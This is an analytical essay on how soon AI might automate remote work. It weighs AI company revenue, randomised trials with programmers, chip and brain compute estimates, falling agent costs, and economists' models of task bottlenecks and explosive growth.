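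If revenue keeps doubling every year, it will reach $20 trillion in early 2032, near the start of the range Erdil gave for growth without a slowdown. If his slowdown begins only now, revenue will take about 14 years to reach that level, until around 2040. Next year's accounts should help to distinguish the two paths. Annual doubling from the present level implies revenue of about $230 billion for the quarter to October 2027, while the slowing path in the table implies about $175 billion.

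Chip sales are an imperfect proxy for the useful work that AI does. Customers buy chips in the hope of future revenue, so sales can run well ahead of that work, and they can fall when credit becomes scarce. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its computing suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late or not at all without it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

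The $20 trillion target may be a bigger problem, because it depends on employers paying as much for AI labour as they now pay people. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, spending of $2 trillion would be enough, and NVIDIA's revenue is only about two doublings short of that. Erdil expects AI labour to be expensive at first, so his revenue-based forecast partly depends on a claim about running costs.

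### What AI companies earn

The revenue of AI developers is closer to what customers pay for the work itself. The two largest independent developers had these results in late 2026:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September | $16.96 billion | $10 billion (unconfirmed) |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% (unconfirmed) |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion, end of October | $50 billion, end of November (unconfirmed) |
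| Operating loss, July to September | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion (unconfirmed) |

The filing Anthropic made to sell shares lists its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, roughly a tenfold increase each year (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reflects accounting charges caused by a rise in the company's valuation. The operating loss for that half-year was $693 million.

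OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. The quarterly figure comes from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the company declined to comment. The run rate also comes from unnamed people, cited in a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). They said it had hardly moved in two months, largely because customers were unimpressed by GPT-6.2. Reuters could not verify the November figure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, though it had its own source for $50 billion in September. Such leaks can be very inaccurate. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the run rate was nearing $70 billion.

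The two run rates add up to $131 billion, about 0.7% of Erdil's $20 trillion. The sum is rough because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic includes them in its revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of some, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains.

Sceptics are right that employers have not handed most remote work to AI, but the revenue trend supports their case much less. The combined run rate would reach $20 trillion in early 2030 if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, or in early 2034 if it doubled once a year. There are signs of a slowdown, since Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% and OpenAI's run rate stalled. But growth of 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year. Anthropic's run rate also rose by $10 billion in October while OpenAI's was flat, so some of OpenAI's difficulty may be that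 customers preferred its rival.

OpenAI's losses are a reason to be cautious about treating its revenue as proof of value. It spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned, so investors are paying for part of what customers receive. But some of that money goes into future models, and Anthropic earns more and nearly breaks even.

Patel predicted that by 2030 AI would generate hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue without having automated all office work. The industry could pass that level well before then, which would make his claim about office work the more interesting part of the prediction.

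### Trials with programmers

Revenue shows what customers think AI is worth. Randomised trials can show whether it saves them time, and one would expect it to save the most time in programming.

For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects involved. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

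Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, where expert programmers worked on mature code with strict quality standards. They warned against concluding that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models would not help in this one.

The size of the effect is also less certain than the headline suggests. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the same data and finds that AI made a typical task 19% slower but increased the programmers' total hours by 24%. With a method suited to so few people, the interval just includes zero. The data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

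The gap between how much the programmers thought AI sped them up and their recorded times may be the finding that holds up best. They believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, which is a reason to doubt surveys, the source of much of the evidence that AI makes people productive.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the original group now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, while new recruits finished 4% faster. Both results were consistent with no effect, since the intervals ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits.

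METR considers these numbers unreliable because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one person completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

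### From more code to more output

Outside trials, programmers are producing much more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Pull requests per person had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the order. A programmer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, then grew with experience. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the gain was 1.5-fold.

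The programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so those keenest on it may have gained the most. They did not reach the target merely by working longer or splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company produced more code partly because it shifted much of the checking to software.

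Epoch AI looked for very large productivity gains in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On a small but growing share of working days, contributors completed changes that three AI models estimated would take an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. The result depends on the accuracy of those estimates, but it suggests that an average can obscure dramatic changes in a few people's work.

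More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. People still have to decide what to build, then test and release it. Estimates of time saved can also overstate the value of AI. METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. She may save many hours compared with building it by hand, but without AI she might not have thought it worth building.

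### Profits, wages and national output

Effects on whole firms are harder to find. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as a year before. That share would not rise if companies that already benefited were gaining more.

Denmark has better data on workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations that use chatbots heavily and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no measurable effect of chatbots on either, and ruled out an average effect above 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, which is small enough to go undetected in such records. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were common, so they are weak evidence about the effects of 2026 models.

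National statistics are an even less sensitive measure of AI progress. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is just over 0.1% of world output. Even if the work were worth three times what customers paid, it would amount to less than 0.5%. Productivity can change by more than that in a year for reasons unrelated to AI, so the absence of a visible jump only rules out very large effects.

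### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

The best-known pessimistic forecast of AI's effect on productivity is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024. That year, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it. His method multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each:

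- About 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, are open to AI.
- Companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks, which is about 14% of their total cost.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu lowered this to about 0.53% because the experiments behind the savings estimate used tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

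The multiplication is sound for small changes, so the accuracy of the result depends on the inputs. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the savings came from early experiments with chatbots in writing and customer support. If companies used AI for all of the exposed tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be almost 6%. Acemoglu also left out any large effect of AI on scientific discovery. His estimate of how the AI of 2023 might affect the economy is reasonable, but it doesn't account for systems that can take over most remote work.

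### Whether a small effect today implies a late date

A common reply is that studies trail the technology. Platformer points out that the programmers in METR's first trial mainly used models that newer ones had replaced by the time people were citing the result. This is a good reason to discount the 19% slowdown as a description of late 2026. The objection is weaker against the evidence as a whole, because the studies of pull requests and releases are recent and still suggest that finished output lags behind activity.

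Some gains also reach people without appearing in output statistics. Someone who gets free advice from a chatbot instead of paying an adviser may be better off while measured output falls. Large benefits to consumers could go unmeasured in this way, but large-scale replacement of workers hardly could, because it would shrink payrolls or raise output per worker.

The more serious objection is that revenue and productivity may stay low until shortly before AI can do whole jobs. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in a job at almost no cost, and the worker spends all the time saved on the remainder. Output per worker then rises to

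1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. Going from 0 to 10% automation raises output by 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. Steady progress in what AI can do would therefore have a small effect for years and then a very large one. Patel gives another reason to expect a late jump. The best office workers create far more value than typical ones, so AI that matches an average worker may disappoint, and AI that matches the best may have an explosive effect.

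This makes small effects today weaker evidence that transformative AI is decades away. But it also implies that output per worker should start to climb steeply in the most automated occupations first, and programming is the obvious one to check. By the formula above, a 30% rise in software releases per worker means AI has taken over about 23% of the work that goes into a release. At that stage, each further increase in automation still has a fairly small effect.

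## The running cost of AI labour

Erdil's estimate of how much computing power AI workers will need suggests a date around 2045, as does his revenue forecast. An AI that can do a job will not replace many workers if an hour of its work costs more than an hour of theirs, or if the world has too few chips to run enough copies. Erdil expects both obstacles because he thinks the tasks AI masters last will need the most computing power.

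### Chips and brains

Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, the world's eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP per second, some 2,000 times the 4 × 10^21 that NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform at the end of 2024. Models still need more data than people to learn the same thing, and Erdil expects them at first to need at least as much computing as the workers they replace. He therefore suggests that AI work will overtake human work in economic importance around the time AI systems use as much computing as all human brains.

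To date that point, he extends the trend in chip prices. In 20 years, he expects a dollar to buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. If the world then spent $10 trillion a year on data-centre computing, it would get

10^13 dollars × 3 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar / 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP per second

This is about 12 times the total for all human brains. If chip performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, a twelvefold gain takes a little over nine years, so the same $10 trillion would match all human brains combined by about 2036. The calculation gives 2045 only if spending takes that long to reach $10 trillion, or if AI needs about 12 times as much computing as a brain.

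### The chips installed by 2026

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed with that of an NVIDIA H100. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision Erdil uses, so on his assumption each H100-equivalent matches one brain in computing power. His figure for 2024 agrees well with Epoch AI's later estimates of NVIDIA's shipments, which total four to five million H100-equivalents by the end of that year.

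The total has since grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies 20 million in all. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, the leading makers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown 2.5-fold a year. If the 20 million figure is for the end of 2025, the total was around 40 million by autumn 2026, or one chip for every 200 people.

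The table shows how long it would take to close this gap, and how the date changes if Erdil's assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten. One column assumes that computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports it did over the past year. The other assumes that capacity grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar.

| Computing needed | Multiple of the 2026 stock | Date if the stock grows 2.6-fold a year | Date if it grows 1.3-fold a year |
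|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Erdil's estimate | 20 | 2030 | 2038 |
| Erdil's estimate | 200 | 2032 | 2047 |
| Ten times Erdil's estimate | 2,000 | 2035 | 2056 |

A tenfold error moves the date by about two and a half years with fast growth and by almost nine with slow growth. Errors of that size are quite possible. In a 2020 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith used several methods to estimate the brain's computing power, and one of them gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Nobody knows how efficiently future AI will use its computing power compared with a brain, either.

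Neither growth rate is likely to last. To keep the stock growing 2.6-fold a year until 2032, the industry would have to double its spending every year, to more than $40 trillion. The slow rate would hold only if spending never rose. If spending grew tenfold, to Erdil's $10 trillion, the remaining factor of 20 would have to come from better chips, which would take about 11 years and put the date around 2038.

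### How many workers AI has to match

Erdil's reasoning concerns people who do remote work, but his total counts everyone, including infants and farmers, and every hour, including sleep. Suppose 500 million people do remote work for 2,000 hours a year. Chips running day and night could supply those hours with the equivalent of about 115 million brains, only three times the stock of autumn 2026.

That version overstates how much AI labour the world's chips could supply, because chips seldom reach their peak speed and developers use many of them for training. If only a tenth of the world's capacity did useful inference, the gap would be about 29-fold. It would close in 2030 at the fast growth rate and around 2039 at the slow one.

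Another estimate of capacity starts from chip memory rather than the human brain. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory that makers will have shipped for AI chips by the end of 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. If the agents on frontier models worked around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 145 to 750 million full-time employees. The estimate is for agents like today's, which can't yet do most whole jobs. A system that could might use far more computing per hour of work, but if it used about the same amount, a shortage of chips would not delay automation by decades.

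Raw FLOP may also understate recent growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, because memory and the connections between chips often limit agents more than arithmetic speed does. Epoch AI calculates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year.

### The shrinking advantage of machines

Erdil argues that computers' advantage over people in speed and cost has been shrinking with each new kind of task. People often assume instead that once a computer can do a task, it soon does it far faster and more cheaply than a person. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, was less than ten times faster in 2025. Moravec's paradox would predict this trend.

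Agents also use a lot of computing power, because the model has to run each time they plan, call other software, look at the result and try again. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which agentic coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat.

Erdil's comparison is good evidence that AI will not be vastly cheaper than people when it first manages their hardest tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about the years after that. The speeds he gives are for different tasks, so they do not show how the cost of one task changes as the technology improves. Speed is also an imperfect guide to cost, because a fast agent may be expensive and an employer may be able to afford a hundred copies of a slow one.

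### What a chip earns

Erdil supports his view with the AI industry's revenue per chip. In early 2025 the world had a few million H100-equivalents, and the industry's annual revenue was probably in the low tens of billions of dollars. That comes to about $10,000 per chip per year, close to world output per person. He adds that revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT's release, even though models had become much more capable.

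The 2026 figure depends on which chips are counted. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate of $131 billion is only about $3,300 per chip when divided among all 40 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms would add about 10% to that revenue, and other companies would add an unknown amount. Revenue per chip may therefore have fallen, and Erdil wrote in 2025 that a fall by the end of the decade would not surprise him.

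But OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They earn between $16,000 and $22,000 per chip if their share has stayed the same, and between $8,000 and $11,000 if it has doubled.

Anthropic's accounts give a cleaner comparison. In 2023 the company spent $433 million on computing and took in about 9 cents of revenue for each dollar spent. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion and took in about $1.70 per dollar. Some of this improvement reflects a young company finding customers, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models do not earn more from the same computing.

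Even so, $1.70 is not a huge return. Competition can hold prices near cost, so revenue understates what AI is worth to customers. But if a chip could reliably do $100,000 worth of office work a year, companies would bid the price of using one much closer to that amount. Erdil is right that this has not happened.

### The hourly cost of agents

Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Tasks can still be expensive, however, because newer models often use many more tokens on each one.

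In late 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimated what agents cost per hour of human work by dividing the cost of attempting a task as long as the model's 50% time horizon by the time a person would need. The data came from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon lengthens as METR spends more on tokens. Extra spending lengthens the horizon substantially at first, then by less and less, until it hardly grows at all.

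At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost far more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its horizon of an hour and a half. One attempt by o3 at such a task would cost $525. Since half of the attempts fail, each success would cost over $1,000, compared with $180 for the engineer.

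Ord infers that some of the growth in METR's time horizons comes from spending that cannot keep rising, and that practical use will increasingly lag behind the chart. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, which may be several times too high.

High spending can also mean that users find the work worth paying for. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. OpenAI does not pay those prices, so this is weaker evidence than spending by outside customers.

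### Fixed performance and the frontier

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, which accounts for longer answers. The price of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once if better performance requires many more tokens. For example, if computing a token becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as many tokens, the cost of the best performance rises tenfold.

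The estimate is least certain for SWE-bench Verified, the study's programming benchmark and the one closest to paid work. The central estimate is a 4.7-fold fall in price per year, but it comes from 13 data points, and the 90% interval includes a price rise.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives Ord a similar answer. Ord looked at models that were the best available at release, so his figures do not measure how much cheaper the same ability later became. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost. Developers had trained models to reason more briefly, and they can also train small models to imitate large ones. Better chips reduce the cost further.

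Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Even at $50,000, the AI might be worth using if human programmers charged more. However, prices may stop falling so fast, since a model can probably become too small to be a good general agent. Small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on less familiar work, so benchmark prices may overstate the fall in costs.

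*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most cautious estimate, based on a price index for the whole market in text and code models. At constant capability, the listed price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10 to 59%). The fall came entirely from new models that were more capable at similar prices, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

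Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but his data were poorly suited to the question. He had a single measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His series also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman had used earlier that year to estimate a thirteenfold annual fall in the cost of completing tasks. He says his results cannot be used to test theirs.

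Zhu's index also averages over models of every quality, while the faster estimates mostly track the cheapest model that reaches a certain standard. An employer who wants to replace a worker would look for the cheapest adequate model, so the faster estimates are more useful for forecasting automation.

### From the first system to an affordable one

Suppose the first AI able to do some office job costs 100 times as much as the employee. The table shows how long the AI's cost would take to fall to the employee's if wages stayed the same.

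| Basis | Yearly fall in price | Years until AI costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman: completed tasks | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI: fixed capability, fast end | 10-fold | 2 |
| Epoch AI: fixed capability, slow end | 5-fold | 2.9 |
| Zhu: price per token across the market | 1.7-fold | 9 |
| Better chips alone | 1.3-fold | 18 |

The initial cost matters for a forecast of the next two or three years. Epoch AI expects a chip shortage soon, which would raise that cost by making the best models more expensive. The later cost matters much more for a forecast that runs to 2045. The best model may get more expensive every year, but an accountant's job doesn't get correspondingly harder, so an employer can wait for a cheaper model that does the job equally well. Much of the fall in price comes from using less computing per task, which lets the same chips do more work.

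Running costs could therefore add decades to timelines only if the first capable systems were extremely expensive or if prices soon began to fall much more slowly. If costs fell only as fast as chips improve, a system that cost 1,000 times as much as an employee would take 26 years to match the employee's cost. If costs fell fivefold each year, it would take a little over four years.

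## Tasks that stay with humans and limit growth

Even very cheap AI labour would add little to total output if people still had to do some essential work at their old pace. Such work is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits total output however fast other tasks become. For example, if AI could design a house in a minute but builders still took six months to build it, buyers would get their houses only slightly sooner.

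Some economists argue that tasks that stay with humans will keep growth modest long after AI becomes highly capable. The best known of them, Charles Jones of Stanford, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). He argues that its economic effects will come late, even if the capability comes early.

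### Substitution and the cost disease

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms or customers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. Machines then take a smaller share of spending, because their use has grown by less than their price has fallen. At an elasticity of 1 the shares stay the same, and above 1 the input that became cheaper takes a larger share. At zero, more of one input cannot make up for a lack of the other, as with left and right shoes.

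Low elasticities produce Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more than before. Musicians would leave if their pay didn't keep up with other wages, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, note that agriculture and manufacturing have shrunk as shares of the economy for the same reason. As productive sectors shrink, growth depends more on work that is essential but hard to improve.

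Computers seem to follow the pattern too. Their share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s.

### A worked example

Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks. A standard formula for total output is

Y = (average of x^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

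Here x is the amount of each task that gets done and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (average of 1/x)

At the start, x is 1 for every task, so output is 1. If AI then does half of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, 1/x falls to zero for those tasks, so the average of 1/x across all tasks falls to 0.5 and output doubles. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, x doubles for those tasks, the average falls to 0.25 and output quadruples. If AI does 90% of the tasks, output rises tenfold if the displaced workers don't move and 100-fold if they do.

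| Elasticity between tasks | Half free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1× | 2× | 1× | 10× |
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 2.7× | 2.7× | 27× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 4× | 10× | 100× |
| 1 or more (easy substitution) | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, partial automation can raise output only up to a cap, even if machines are infinitely productive at the tasks they do. The cap depends heavily on whether workers can move to the tasks that remain. Automating the last few tasks also raises output far more than automating the same number earlier. At an elasticity of 0.5 with workers free to move, each halving of the share of tasks left to humans quadruples maximum output, so going from 2% to 1% has the same proportional effect as automating the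 first 50%.

AI would not really provide unlimited free work. If it did 100 times the original amount of each automated task, the 100-fold gain in the table would shrink to about 53-fold. A shortage of chips could therefore reduce the gain substantially once few human tasks remained.

### Automation and steady growth

Automation has gone on for two centuries without a lasting rise in US growth. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person still grows at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

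Aghion, Jones and Jones offer an explanation. In their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. People crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, which never quite disappear. If nothing else improves, growth in output per person settles at about

automation rate / (1 − σ)

With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 4%. In Aghion and colleagues' example, capital ends up with about a third of income and workers with about two-thirds, even though machines do almost all the tasks. Near-complete automation can therefore go together with ordinary, steady growth.

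In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a draft they label preliminary, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a related model to US data. They call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". To estimate how quickly work was automated, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks in each sector were automated at different dates. They conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In their model, if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the private business sector would have lost about 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

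These results rely on ChatGPT's estimates of automation, a method Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic." If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### Projected growth with weak links

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation helps produce ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They consider two cases, one based on private business as a whole and one in which the entire economy automates like the computer industry.

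| | Past trends continue | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual gain relative to people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Explosion, if machines can eventually do every task | After 2100 | Around 2060 |

In the slow case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. Whether a few tasks stay with humans forever makes no visible difference for 75 years. After that, growth falls towards 0.5%, the rate at which people themselves are assumed to improve, if those tasks stay with humans, and explodes if they don't.

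In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) presented slightly faster simulations in May, with growth reaching 13% in the computer-like case. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor dates that figure to 2040 but expects growth of at least 30% by then, because he or she thinks automation will come sooner. Even 13% growth would be far from business as usual, since the economy would double in under six years.

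Jones and Tonetti make a separate calculation that may be more relevant to the automation of remote work. They suppose that cognitive labour accounts for a third of US output and that AI does all of it, in unlimited quantity. Output then rises by only about 19% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, the value they prefer. It rises by 50% at 0.5 and more than triples at 0.75.

The 19% figure leaves out what happens to the people AI replaces. If there are as many of them as there are workers in other jobs, and they learn to do those jobs equally well, the labour available for the remaining human tasks doubles. The same formula then gives a gain of about 48%, even before firms build more equipment for the added workers. Many office workers could not quickly become electricians or nurses, so the gain in the first few years would probably be between 19% and 48%.

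### Which tasks might remain

The models estimate how much bottlenecks matter but don't identify which tasks will be bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The obstacle to automating the wiring is robotics. Jones and Tonetti also mention professional sport, which stays human because spectators want to watch people.

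General physical work is the most plausible large bottleneck, since robots still generalise much less well than chatbots. How much it limits growth depends on whether developers can give robots the necessary skill. Once they can, manufacturers should be able to make robots in large numbers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a price of around $100,000 for an advanced industrial robot in the mid-2010s. At that price, many employers in rich countries would already want a robot that could do most manual jobs for several years.

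Research may also have bottlenecks. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but Jones observes that people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI may learn to make such choices, but it would still have to wait for some physical experiments. A trial that measures five-year survival, for example, takes at least five years. Running many trials at once would help, but it would not shorten a sequence in which each trial depends on the last. Compute may similarly constrain AI research.

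A lack of trust in AI can keep people in a process even when AI could do most of it. Models that invent facts need human checkers where errors have serious consequences, and companies may limit the independence of systems they cannot control. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people keep a quarter of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one-third. Output then rises eightfold at most, if workers move to the tasks that remain. If that gain took more than eight years, growth would average less than 30% a year, the level they call explosive.

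Governments could impose a similar limit by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold back growth for decades, because the forgone income would be so large. They cite Britain's ban on the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s and the government had abandoned by the 1840s. This precedent shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners who want it. It is weaker evidence about domestic restrictions, which courts and licensing bodies can enforce, as Erdil and Besiroglu's own comparison with nuclear power suggests.

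The available land and energy might allow output to grow by a factor of nearly 100, even with no improvement in efficiency. Only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land is built up, and by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use. These figures bear on the eventual size of the economy, but they do not show how fast people could build power stations and data centres. AI also cannot create more land in the places where people most want to live.

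### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks restrict partial automation, but argue that AI able to do *all* tasks would remove them and let companies manufacture labour. Extra output could fund more AI workers and more research, which would produce still more output. Using an estimate of how much harder new ideas become to find, they calculate that growth would accelerate if doubling all machines and AI workers raised output by at least about 60%. Many economists assume that such a doubling would roughly double output, at least if nothing else were scarce.

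Their argument does not depend entirely on new ideas. They estimated that, at 2023 hardware prices, enough computing to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. If an AI with that much computing did the work of an average employee, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year just by building more AI workers and equipment. Growth that fast would not be feasible at $150,000 per worker. They left out the cost of robot bodies and assumed that software has caught up with the brain.

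A larger problem is how quickly firms could build everything else. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and has managed about 15% in single years. Erdil and Besiroglu think about 30% is plausible when AI can help with construction. No large economy has grown that fast, though, and China was copying technology that already existed elsewhere.

Erdil and Besiroglu also dispute the lesson Jones draws from history. US growth has been steady for 150 years, but world growth accelerated greatly over the preceding millennia. A larger population produced more ideas, which supported a larger population still. That feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, and AI workers could restore it. Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They think each objection they assess is unlikely to prevent it, but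 warn against high confidence in the result.

### Whether history understates substitution

Another objection is that evidence from ordinary machines cannot show how easily AI will replace people. Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 partly on a review of many studies, while other estimates range from about 0.4 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87 and consider values below about one-third implausibly low. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes that one of the best-known estimates is for traditional capital, not AI. But *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that models in which machines replace workers perfectly need an elasticity far above existing estimates.

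This objection is weaker against Jones and Tonetti than it may seem, because their model already lets a machine fully replace a worker in any task it can do. The low elasticity is *between* tasks, as when faster house design does not make up for slow building. A very human-like AI need not change that elasticity, but it would change how many tasks remain for people and how fast that number falls.

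The two sides disagree more about this pace. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate a task as soon as a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself brings no gain, and the benefit comes later as the machine improves. If AI suddenly became able to do thousands of tasks at a tenth of the human cost, output would jump, and a model fitted to gradual automation would not predict the jump. Erdil expects the first AI workers to be expensive, which would make Jones and Tonetti's assumption more realistic.

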